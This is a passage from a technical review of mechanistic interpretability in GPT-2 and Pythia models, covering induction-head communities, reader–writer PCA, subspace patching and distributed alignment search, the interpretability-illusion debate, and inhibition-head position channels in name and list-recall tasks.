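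The map also ranks previous-token head 4.11 first among the K-composition writers into each of the five induction heads. The component scores of Merullo and colleagues had not revealed head 4.11's link to one of these, head 5.5, probably because the signal is spread over many directions.

Head 4.11 ranks first, but this doesn't prove that it writes specifically for induction heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that its output overlaps strongly with the keys of many later heads. Recovering the wiring also required running the model, because the weights alone determined the five communities but didn't show which one was relevant to induction.

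### Freezing a community

A cluster of heads is not always a working circuit. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) grouped heads that tend to be active together and then disabled each group. The groups passed this test in two ordinary models with about a billion parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs, the clustering was also statistically significant, but disabling the heads improved the model's predictions.

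Wang ran a similar test on the 30-head community, using prompts of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. GPT-2 small has a loss of 12.61 on the first half and 0.21 on the second, where it can copy. The difference, 12.40, is the induction gain. Wang froze heads by replacing what each one gathers from the text with its average, so the heads still wrote an output, but it no longer depended on the text. Wang compared each set of heads with five random control sets that had the same number of heads in each layer.

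| Heads frozen | Number | Gain destroyed | Median of controls | Added loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| The other community heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
| Community without the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

Freezing the whole community nearly eliminates copying. The loss on the second half rises to 11.76, while the loss on the first half barely changes. The fourth row is the most informative because it shows that the community contains more than known induction heads. Freezing either head 4.11 or the other 24 heads does little damage, but freezing them together destroys 72.9% of the gain, so each can probably compensate for the loss of the other. The result for the 24 heads alone is less convincing because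 freezing one of their five control sets destroyed 36.1% of the gain.

The results from other models are mixed:

- GPT-2 medium gives the cleanest replication. Its 47-head community accounts for 93.4% of the gain, against 2.0% for controls, even though its five strongest induction heads account for only 4.7%.
- In GPT-2 large the community has 184 heads. Freezing it destroyed all of the gain but added 4.8 to the loss on ordinary text, and random sets of the same size destroyed 20–24%.
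- In Pythia-160m, freezing the community destroyed 86.2%, against 27.4% for controls matched by layer.
- Pythia-2.8B's community has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Freezing it destroyed 97.1%, while freezing 443 of the 581 heads outside it destroyed only 2.9%. This is strong evidence that copying depends on the community, but the community is too large to narrow the search much.
- In GPT-Neo, random sets destroyed between 63.5% and 97.1%, so the test shows nothing.

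Wang tested only the induction community in each model, because its function was known in advance. The function of the other communities, if they have one, is still unknown.

The map also helped somewhat in identifying which neurons matter. The 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 small with the highest combined scores into the induction heads accounted for 19.5% of the gain, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. The top 100 accounted for less than 1%, so the contribution is spread across many neurons.

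### Two directions that many heads use

The last part of the study looks for important directions in the stream instead of important pairs. Wang calls the method reader–writer PCA. For a direction $v$ of length 1, it adds up the squared scores between $v$ and every matrix through which a head reads or writes, plus the embedding, position and unembedding matrices. With each matrix $X$ arranged to have one row per stream dimension, the total is

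$$v^{\top} S\, v, \qquad S = \sum_X \frac{X X^{\top}}{\|X\|_F^2} .$$

In GPT-2 small, the sum covers 579 matrices, and dividing by $\|X\|_F^2$ gives each the same weight. The directions with the largest totals are the leading eigenvectors of $S$. From the top ten, Wang selects the two whose overlap with the position matrix is highest relative to their overlap with the token embedding. Wang reasons that induction depends on position, and that deleting directions that carry a lot of token information would harm everything the model does.

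Wang then removed these two directions from the stream before every layer and before the unembedding. Each comparison method also removed two dimensions: the directions in which activations vary most (activation PCA), the coordinates with the largest activations, or the directions in which the position matrix varies most (positional PCA). The table gives the share of the induction gain that each removal destroyed.

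| Model | Reader–writer PCA | Activation PCA | Outlier coordinates | Positional PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 87.4% | 57.5% | 31.3% |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 88.5% | 71.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 86.6% | −19.0% | 2.0% |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 42.0% | 35.4% | 32.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 78.0% | 83.5% | 87.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 84.5% | 36.5% | 68.1% |

Reader–writer PCA is the only method that destroys most of the gain in all six models. Deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3.0%. (The negative figure for GPT-2 large arises because deleting the outlier coordinates hurt predictions of the first half more than the second. The model could still copy.)

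The same deletions also raised the loss on ordinary text. The increases are in nats, the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms:

| Model | Reader–writer PCA | Activation PCA | Outlier coordinates | Positional PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.6 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 8.1 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
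| Pythia-2.8B | 9.7 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8.6 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 9.3 |

The first column casts doubt on whether the directions from reader–writer PCA are specific to induction, especially in Pythia. Guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. A working language model typically has a loss of 2 or 3 on ordinary text, so adding 8 to 10 makes it about as bad as guessing. A model that damaged would lose almost any ability, so its failure to copy is weak evidence of what the two directions normally carry. In Pythia-2.8B, positional PCA destroyed slightly more of the gain and did less general damage.

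The evidence is better for the GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 small, the deletion raised the loss on the copied half from 0.25 to 11.89 but raised the loss on the first half by only 0.28. Activation PCA destroyed a similar share of the gain but raised the loss on ordinary text more than four times as much. The deletion still added 1.6 nats on ordinary text, which cuts the probability of the correct token by a factor of about five on average. Freezing the 30-head community destroyed slightly more of the gain and added only 0.51 nats. Losing the ability to copy would itself hurt predictions of ordinary text, but the comparison suggests that most of the deletion's 1.6 nats comes from other damage.

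Random directions are also a weak control. The method starts with directions that many components use, so the fairer comparison is with the 44 other pairs from the same top ten. Wang reports only one of these pairs, in one model, Pythia-160m. Deleting the two directions with the highest totals, regardless of position, destroyed 46% of the gain, compared with 95.8% for the pair the method chose, so the position criterion clearly helped in that case.

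The directions selected by reader–writer PCA differ partly from those of the comparison methods. Its plane always includes a direction mostly outside each of the other planes, with a cosine of no more than 0.35. In Pythia-6.9B, however, the methods overlap considerably, as its closest direction has a cosine of 0.83 with the activation plane and 0.84 with the outlier plane. Activation PCA and outlier coordinates nearly share a direction in most of the models.

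Wang excluded GPT-Neo from this experiment because deleting two random directions already destroyed 60–98% of its induction gain. The exclusion is reasonable, since no result from that model could have been informative, but it limits the finding to six of the seven models in the map.

### Estimating position in rotary models

Rotary models have no position matrix to compare directions with, so Wang estimated one by running the models on 32 sequences, each a beginning-of-text token followed by 127 random tokens. Wang averaged the residual stream at each position halfway through the model, which cancels most of the tokens' effect, then subtracted the overall average to leave what depends on position. For Pythia-160m, every sample size from 4 to 128 sequences led to the same two directions. The ten candidate directions still come from the weights alone, but in Pythia the choice among them depends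 on activations.

The estimate includes the first position, whose residual stream vector is unusually long. A direction could therefore count as positional mostly because it distinguishes the first token from the rest. Many heads attend to that token by default, so deleting such a direction could disrupt much of the model. This could explain the heavy damage to the Pythia models, but the study doesn't test it.

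Induction is also only partly positional in these models. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) reports that, in four rotary models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the heads with the strongest induction behaviour depended unusually little on the rotary encoding. This is expected of heads that match tokens by content, wherever the tokens occur. The previous-token heads that supply them do need positional information, but in a rotary model they can get it from the rotation of queries and keys instead of reading it from the residual stream.

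## How can one test whether a signal travels along a chosen subspace?

To test whether a model uses a subspace, researchers change the part of an activation that lies in the subspace, leave the rest alone, and see what happens. If the columns of $V$ are an orthonormal basis of the subspace, then $VV^{\top}x$ is the part of $x$ inside it. The three basic interventions are

$$\underbrace{x - VV^{\top}x}_{\text{removal}}, \qquad \underbrace{x + \alpha v}_{\text{addition}}, \qquad \underbrace{x_B + VV^{\top}(x_A - x_B)}_{\text{patching}} .$$

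In patching, $x_B$ comes from the prompt under test and $x_A$ from a paired prompt. The table shows all three applied to the four-number stream $(3,3,5,5)$, using the line through $w = (1,1,0,0)$ and a paired prompt whose stream is $(1,1,2,2)$.

| Intervention | Stream | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3, 5, 5) | 13 | 9 |
| Remove $w$ | (0, 0, 5, 5) | 10 | 0 |
| Add $2w$ | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 15 | 15 |
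| Patch along $w$ | (1, 1, 5, 5) | 11 | 3 |
| The same patch, for C only | (1, 1, 5, 5) for C | 13 | 3 |

### What each result would establish

If removing a subspace damages a behaviour, the behaviour depended on something in that subspace. But removal affects every component that reads from the subspace, so it can't show which reader mattered. It doesn't isolate a writer either. If a third component had added $(2,0,0,0)$, removing the line through $w$ would also delete the $(1,1,0,0)$ part of that output. If removal does no damage, backup components may have compensated, as they did when Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers.

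Adding a vector shows that something downstream responds to the direction, but not that any component normally writes there. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the response is unnatural. A circuit separates class A from class B with three neurons, one of which is silent on every natural input. Adding the difference between the two class averages to the two class B inputs makes the circuit assign both to class A. One input is reclassified only because the silent neuron becomes active, while the other is reclassified through a neuron that real class A inputs also use.

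Subspace patching replaces the residual stream's projection onto the subspace with the projection the model produced on another real prompt. If the two prompts differ in one property and the patch changes the output accordingly, the subspace seems to carry that property. The patch still affects every later component that reads from the subspace, and it replaces what all earlier components wrote there.

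Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to trace the name circuit, narrows the test to a particular writer and reader. One run replaces the writer's output, holds all other heads at their recorded values and saves what the reader computes. A final run inserts only that saved value and lets everything after the reader respond. The MLPs recompute in the first of these runs, so the tested link includes routes through them. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents the method as a general way to state claims about where a behaviour arises. However, as *The Same But Different* (2024) points out, path patching on its own identifies only which heads matter. To test a subspace as well, one can replace only part of the writer's output. If the writer adds $\Delta_B$ on the original prompt and $\Delta_A$ on the other, the reader receives

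$$x_B + VV^{\top}(\Delta_A - \Delta_B).$$

Holding the MLPs fixed too would leave only the direct connection, so a change in the reader would be evidence that the writer affects it through this subspace.

### Learning the subspace

These tests need a subspace to start with. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), finds one by gradient descent. It learns a rotation of the activation space while the model's weights stay fixed. DAS patches the first $k$ rotated coordinates between prompts and adjusts the rotation to make the model give the desired answer $c$ after the patch. The loss is $-\log p(c)$, averaged over many pairs of prompts.

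Researchers have to choose the subspace's size, $k$, in advance, though a later version of the method in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it too. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the percentage of patches after which the model gives the desired answer.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) selects a subspace because patching it changes the output, so a large effect partly reflects the search itself. DAS also doesn't identify which components write to or read from the subspace. Testing on new names and sentence templates can rule out the possibility that the search memorized its examples, but even a subspace that generalizes perfectly may not be one the model normally uses.

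### An illusion in two numbers

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$. Coordinate $a$ is 1 or −1 depending on some property of the prompt, but no later component reads it. Changing $b$ would change the output, but $b$ is always 0.

To patch along $(1,1)$ from the prompt with $a = 1$ into the one with $a = -1$, we use the unit vector $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. The activations' projections on it are $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$, which differ by $\sqrt2$, so the patch gives

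$$(-1,0) + \sqrt2\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1) = (0,1).$$

The patch has turned a difference in $a$ into a value of $b$ that never occurs naturally. The output changes as if the direction $(1,1)$ carried the property, but the change comes through a route the model never uses. The output stays the same if we patch $a$ alone, because no component reads $a$, or $b$ alone, because $b$ has the same value in both prompts. It also stays the same if we patch both, which gives $(1,0)$.

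Makelov and colleagues call a direction like $a$ causally disconnected and one like $b$ dormant. If the patch direction is at angle $\alpha$ to the disconnected direction, the change along the dormant direction is proportional to $\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$. This is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for strong effects tends to select an equal mixture of the two directions.

Many directions in an MLP's neuron activations are disconnected, meaning that changes along them have no effect on the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, each layer's 3,072 neurons write to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity are disconnected.

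### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues tested this on indirect object identification. They paired prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names, and trained one DAS direction on the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and another on the residual stream just after that layer. Both lie between the inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP.

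In the table, "reduction" is the percentage by which a patch lowers the logit difference between the correct name and the wrong one. If it is above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average. The visible part of the MLP direction is the part that the MLP's output matrix can pass on to the residual stream, and the visible part of the residual stream direction is the part that the queries of the three name mover heads can read.

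| What they patched | MLP: reduction | MLP: accuracy | Stream: reduction | Stream: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its visible part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its invisible part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its invisible part is removed, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. The stream direction passes both checks. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention.

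The MLP result also held for a 100-dimensional subspace. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 62%, but the reduction fell to 17% when the researchers split the subspace's basis vectors into visible and invisible parts and patched the space spanned by both. They also trained a direction on an MLP with random weights, which can't reflect anything the real layer learned. Adding the resulting change in that MLP's output to the real layer's output lowered the logit difference even more than patching the direction in the trained MLP did.

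One experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL used 40 pairs of facts covering eight relations. Patching a learned direction in an MLP's activations could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Patching the whole MLP activation, or only the part of that direction that affects the MLP's output, had no such effect.

They linked this to ROME, a method that edits a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to an MLP's output weights. In layers 20 to 35, they could closely approximate ROME's edits by changing the activation along one direction. The rewrite score measures how far an edit raises the new answer's probability, with 1 meaning certainty. Without the direction's invisible part, every score was below 0.001. This helps explain Hase and colleagues' earlier finding that edits can succeed in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

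Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLPs between two communicating components. The neurons usually respond differently to the two values of the signal, and the output matrix can write in almost any direction of the stream.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these directions reflect how the network represents information.

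The first example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input $x$ into $(x,0,x)$ and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, which equals $x$. The third entry carries the signal, so $(0,0,1)$ should pass any reasonable test. But it is the sum of $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, which doesn't affect the output, and $(0,0.4,0.2)$, which does. With an original input of 1 and a replacement of 5, patching along $(0,0,1)$ raises the output from 1 to 5. Using only the part that affects the output raises it to 1.8, which is 20% of the effect, so the check for illusions would reject the correct direction.

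The 20% drop appears only if the visible part is left shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length 1, and rescaling the visible part to that length brings the output back to 5. The reply says that rescaling would make the drop larger, but the patching formula gives the opposite. However, the check can't separate the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. The network's output depends only on the component along $(0,2,1)$, so the illusory direction $(1,1,0)$ has the same rescaled visible part and also passes the rescaled check. GPT-2's MLP has 768 visible dimensions, so the check isn't trivial there.

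Wu and colleagues also argue, without relying on rescaling, that a direction that faithfully tracks a signal will usually have an invisible part, because real inputs make activations vary in both visible and invisible directions. When the same toy network is described in rotated coordinates, it also appears to carry its signal along the supposedly illusory direction. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this about the toy network, but argue that in GPT-2 the rotated coordinates would have to mix MLP neurons with other components that seem to have different functions.

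In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They say an accuracy of 4.2% looks like a failure to find anything, since the model does the task correctly about 92% of the time. They also point out that the logit measure can exaggerate effects. If the correct name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measured reduction is about 50%, yet the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several heads share this signal, so changing one component may not be enough to change the answer.

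For factual recall, the objection is stronger because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and tested on that same pair. It could have learned only to produce one answer and might not work for any other fact.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they got almost the same accuracies as the original, 70% in the stream and 4% in the MLP. Anyone relying on accuracy would have rejected the MLP direction without further checks. But low accuracy doesn't explain why patching the whole MLP has the opposite effect, or why random weights work even better. The disagreement is partly about whether an effect counts as part of a network's mechanism if the network can produce it but doesn't on natural inputs.

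### When a part does more than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a way to measure what is in dispute. It proves that, to first order, the effects of patching orthogonal parts always add up to the effect of the full patch. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the two-number example, patching along $(1,1)$ changes $b$ by 1 and patching along the orthogonal direction $(1,-1)$ changes it by −1, so the full patch has no effect on $b$.

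One study used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train directions throughout six models with up to a billion parameters. At 16,489 of 18,221 sites, patching along the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state. At 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of those effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the entire prompt. Most of the excess disappeared when DAS was trained to match the effect of whole-state patching rather than to produce the largest effect possible. A strong effect from a learned direction is therefore poor evidence that a site carries a signal.

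A larger effect than the full patch doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. Makelov and colleagues' residual stream direction had an effect of 140.7%, against 123.6% for the full patch, yet it passed their other checks. Comparing effect sizes would also miss the illusory direction in the toy network, because its effect exactly equals the full patch's.

### Four safeguards

One check is to keep only the part of the direction that a later component can read. For a head's queries, this means projecting the direction onto the span of the rows of $\widetilde{W}_Q$, the query matrix with normalization folded in, and rescaling the result to length 1. The component must be specified, because Makelov and colleagues found that the later heads' queries together can read the whole stream after layer 8, so every direction there is at least partly readable by one of them. As a baseline, a random direction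 in GPT-2 small has about 29% of its length in the 64 dimensions that one head's queries can read.

In the two-number example, the visible part of $(1,1)$ is $(0,1)$, and patching along it has no effect. But if the reader also responds to $a$ in a way that never affects the output, for example when a head reads a key direction that no query matches, then $(1,1)$ is entirely visible and the check does not detect the illusion.

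**One can check whether the patched values occur naturally.** A value of 1 for $b$ would immediately reveal the problem. Checking each coordinate separately isn't always enough, as Grant and colleagues show with activations that fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining one coordinate from $(r,0)$ with the other from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which lies outside the disc even though each coordinate's value occurs naturally.

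All three intervention methods that Grant and colleagues tested, including DAS, produced unnatural activations. These are harmless if they differ from natural activations only in ways that later computation ignores. A patch that looks harmless in one context can change the answer in another, so it needs testing in several. In a 7-billion-parameter model, adding to DAS a penalty for unnatural activations reduced these deviations without lowering accuracy. The researchers warn that smaller deviations can still activate hidden routes.

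A basic control is to patch random subspaces that have the same number of dimensions as the chosen one and, ideally, change the activation by a similar amount. Averaged over all orientations, patching a random $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional stream has $k/d$ of the first-order effect of patching the full stream. For one direction in GPT-2 small, that is 0.13%. Almost any direction chosen for its effect will have a larger one than this, so a learned subspace needs a stricter control, such as repeating the search on a component with random weights.

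**One test compares the subspace patch with a full-activation patch at the same place.** If only the subspace patch has an effect, that effect needs another explanation, such as the illusion or two real signals that cancel. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting both effects and repeating the subspace patch with later attention weights held fixed. In their experiments, holding these weights fixed removed about three quarters of the total DAS effect at the 4,300 sites where the full patch had no effect.

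Another approach is to choose subspaces without regard to their effects. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces whose activations depend on one another as little as possible. This method would not split the two-number example into $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, because $b$ is always 0, so the readings along both directions are identical.

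For two named components, the full-activation comparison uses two path patches, one that sends the reader all of $\Delta_A - \Delta_B$ and one that sends only the part in the subspace. Even then, a null result may mean only that several heads share the signal. When Wu and colleagues trained DAS in layer 8, accuracy was about 0% for every single head, including the known inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10, but 48% for the whole layer's attention output.

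## What happened when known channels were edited?

Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 small's weights to identify one singular component in each inhibition head as its likely channel to name-mover head 9.9. Editing these components while the model completed sentences about Mary and John changed which of the two names head 9.9 attended to. A similar edit helped the model recall items from lists.

### Removing one direction from a head

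Merullo and colleagues measured an "inhibition score", which is head 9.9's attention to the name that appears once minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the score is 1 if the head attends only to "Mary", 0 if it attends equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and −1 if it attends only to the first "John".

To remove component $k$ from a head, they set its gain to zero in the singular value decomposition:

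$$W_{OV}' = W_{OV} - s_k\, a_k b_k^{\top}.$$

They then split the result back into an output matrix and a value matrix so that the model could run. After this edit, other components can still write along $a_k$, but head 9.9 and every other later reader lose the signal.

Removing the component that best matched head 9.9 generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, even though each edit removed only one of the 256 components in the four heads. In head 7.3, however, removing the component had little effect.

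A second test kept one component per inhibition head and removed the rest.

| Components kept in each inhibition head | Average inhibition score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.7 |
| The one that best matches head 9.9 | 0.3 |
| The one with the largest gain | 0.04 |

The components that best matched the reader retained a little over 40% of the score, while those with the largest gain retained about 6%. A component's match with the reader is therefore a much better guide to its role here than its gain. These channels are incomplete, because more than half of the score depends on the other components.

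### Choosing a name with one number

If a component is a channel, setting its value by hand should control how the reader behaves. Merullo and colleagues replaced an inhibition head's entire output with $\alpha a_k$, a multiple of the component's write direction. This vector comes from the weights and is the same for every prompt, so the head no longer passes on any information about the sentence. They used 200 prompts, half with the repeated name first and half with it second.

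For component 8.10.1, lowering $\alpha$ made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and raising it made the head avoid the second. This happened whichever name was repeated, so the edit could direct the head to either the right or the wrong answer. The signal therefore selects a position, not a particular name. Wang and colleagues had already found that position accounts for most of what the inhibition heads write, and here editing a single direction was enough to control the position signal.

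The equation for attention scores shows what this requires of the rest of the model. Ignoring normalization and the layers in between, adding $\alpha a$ to the stream where head 9.9 computes its query changes its preference for the first name over the second by an amount proportional to

$$\alpha\, a^{\top} W_{QK}\,(x_1 - x_2),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the stream vectors at the two names. If the same $\alpha$ favours the same position in sentence after sentence, then $x_1$ and $x_2$ must differ in a consistent way that reflects their order. The inhibition head can then write the equivalent of "avoid the first", because the names already come with labels that the mover head can read.

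On ordinary prompts, the heads' outputs along this direction have one sign when the first name is the one to avoid and the opposite sign when it is the second. This is good evidence against the illusion described by Makelov and colleagues, in which a patch produces a value that never occurs naturally.

Merullo and colleagues also edited the channel from duplicate-token head 3.0 to the inhibition heads. Just before the inhibition heads, they added vectors from the plane spanned by components 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 to the residual stream at one of the names. This too changed which name head 9.9 avoided. The result supports the claim that these two directions mark a token as a duplicate, but any component that reads the stream at that name could have responded to the added vectors.

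Scaling components from randomly chosen heads, or other components of the heads in the circuit, didn't produce this control over position. Component 8.3.0 is a more demanding comparison because it strongly matches head 9.9's queries. Scaling it changed the inhibition score somewhat but didn't select the first or second name. A strong match in the weights therefore shows that a writer can influence a reader, but not what the influence will be.

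### From attention to answers

Other heads also affect the model's answer, so a change in head 9.9's attention might not change the answer. Merullo and colleagues therefore patched the inhibition channel between pairs of sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names. The patch lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 97.5%, and the model switched to the wrong name in 35% of cases.

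They compared these figures with two results from Makelov and colleagues, shown in the second and last rows of the table below. The table adds two more results from the same study.

| What the researchers patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition channel, chosen from weights | 97.5% | 35% |
| Direction that most shifts the name movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |
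| Direction trained to change the answer | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Whole MLP activation in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |

The MLP in the last row is a weak baseline because it contributes little to the task, so almost anything in the name circuit should have a larger effect. The comparison with the whole residual stream is more informative, and it shows that the channel has a large effect, though the two studies used different sets of prompts. The table has no result for patching the full output of the inhibition heads, which would show how much of their signal lies outside the chosen directions.

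The two measures differ because one is an average and the other counts only changes large enough to switch the answer. A 97.5% reduction brings the average logit difference between the names close to zero. If the patch reduced the logit difference by 110%, 92% and 90.5% on three prompts, the average would be 97.5%, but only the first answer would switch. The channel therefore carries enough of the signal to nearly cancel the usual logit difference, but often not enough to reverse it.

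Makelov and colleagues used a quite different method and found some independent evidence that the inhibition heads write a position signal. They trained a direction in the residual stream using only the model's answers, and these heads turned out to write to it.

### The laundry list

On ordinary web text, the inhibition heads are most active in lists and other places where a repetition would be wrong. For example, after "serotonin, dopamine, and", they attend to the items already named. Merullo and colleagues therefore designed a task with more than two candidates. A prompt might read "Today, I need to buy a cup, a pencil and a leash. First, I'll buy the leash, then the cup, and then the", and the model should answer "pencil". The second sentence lists the items in a shuffled order, so an induction head can't solve the task by copying what came next in the first sentence.

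The test used 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20 objects. GPT-2 small answered 64% correctly with three objects and did worse on longer lists. It also strongly favoured the last item, whether or not it was correct.

Scaling one inhibition component was no longer enough to select any item. It moved head 9.9's attention to the first item or the last, but not reliably to those in between. The attention equation suggests why. If $b_j$ is item $j$'s score without the edit and $c_j$ is its response to the component, the new score is

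$$b_j + \alpha c_j .$$

Suppose three items start with equal scores and have responses of −1, 0 and 1. Any positive $\alpha$ favours the third item and any negative $\alpha$ favours the first, so the middle item never outscores both of the others. A second component with responses of 0, 1 and 0 would make it possible to select the middle item.

The researchers varied three components together, one from each of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. They tried all 9,261 combinations of values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, and ran all the prompts of a given length with each combination. For each combination, they recorded which item received the most attention from head 9.9 on average.

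The settings formed one region in this three-dimensional space for each position in the list. The first and last items had large regions, and each additional item took up a new wedge between them. At about nine or ten items, the wedges became small and began to break up.

The regions follow the items' order across prompts with different objects. As with the two names, this requires the stream at each item to contain information about its place in the list. This result is more important than the wedge shapes, which would not be surprising on their own. When several scores each change linearly with three numbers, the settings at which one score is highest always form a region with flat sides.

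### Setting the position by hand

Merullo and colleagues then set the three components to values from the region that matched the correct answer's position. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% on lists of three objects. On lists of eight, it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy on lists of four.

The researchers had to know which item was missing to choose the channel's setting, so the intervention gave the model information about the answer and isn't a practical way to improve recall. The result shows that later parts of the model can often retrieve the right item when the channel points to it, and that the unmodified model often fails to set the channel correctly.

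The results only partly support the researchers' further claim that the model fails on long lists because items crowd the space. The unmodified model's accuracy had already fallen to about half at four items, well before the regions broke up, so lack of room is unlikely to explain the early errors. Crowding better explains the limit at eight items, where supplying the position still left about half the answers wrong. Even there, the model could have failed at a later step, such as copying the item. The researchers also note that their range of settings may not have been the best.

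Larger models have trouble with the same task, though their accuracy falls more slowly. The tests included OPT and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and the largest Pythia model did well with up to about ten objects. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether larger models have more room in the same kind of channel or use a different mechanism.

### The same channel in Pythia-160m

The name task and the laundry list both require the model to avoid items it has already seen, so they test only one kind of behaviour. Both sets of experiments began with a circuit that other researchers had mapped in GPT-2 small. Merullo and colleagues also looked for the channel in Pythia-160m, a model of similar size that a different group trained on different text.

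Path patching on the name task pointed to one inhibition head, 6.6, that affects mover head 9.5. As in GPT-2, a single component, here 6.6.2, carried most of the signal. This replication shows that the channel occurs in more than one set of weights. However, the researchers again had to run the model to find the heads before looking for the channel between them.

The researchers also tested copies of Pythia saved earlier in training. They projected the copies' activations onto the final model's 6.6.2 direction to track when prompts that differ only in the order of the names came to fall on opposite sides. Adding the final component's matrix to head 6.6 in these earlier copies strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition. The mover head could apparently respond to the signal before head 6.6 sent it at full strength.

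### Inhibition heads in larger models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested for inhibition heads in three models that use about a billion parameters per token. In each model, Xu chose the five heads that attended most clearly from the last token to the repeated name and replaced their outputs with averages. As a control, Xu did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

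| Model | Accuracy on the name task | Change without the inhibition-type heads | Average change without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −33 points | −4 points |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | −32 points | −7 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +1 point | −11 points |

Heads of this type clearly matter in the first two models. In OLMoE, removing them barely changed accuracy but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so they still affected how strongly the model preferred the right name. In Pythia 1B, removing the previous-token heads had a larger effect than removing these heads, lowering accuracy by 82 points.

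In Xu's baseline, GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one on only 57% of prompts, while Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%. The prompts or the scoring must differ in some important way, which is a reason for caution about Xu's other figures. The experiment also can't show whether these heads communicate through one direction, as in GPT-2, because it removed whole heads.

### Position signals in larger models

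The idea that a model identifies an item by its position in a list has more support. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, gave Llama2-7B prompts that place seven objects in seven boxes, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and then ask what one box contains. They found a direction in the activations at the box's label that tracks the order of the boxes. Moving the first box's activation along this direction made the model name later objects instead of the first.

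In one example, one to six equal steps should have changed the model's answer from "coffee" to "stone", "map", "coat", "string", "watch" and "meat", respectively. The model gave the expected answer each time except at three steps, where it repeated "map" instead of answering "coat". Dai and colleagues found similar directions in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

In Llama2-7B, one direction could select items in the middle of the list, which a single inhibition component in GPT-2 small could not do. The difference may be that the researchers edited an activation in layer 8 of 32, which leaves many nonlinear steps before the answer. Those steps could turn equal movements along the direction into a separate signal for each item. By contrast, an inhibition component in GPT-2 small enters the mover head's query almost directly.

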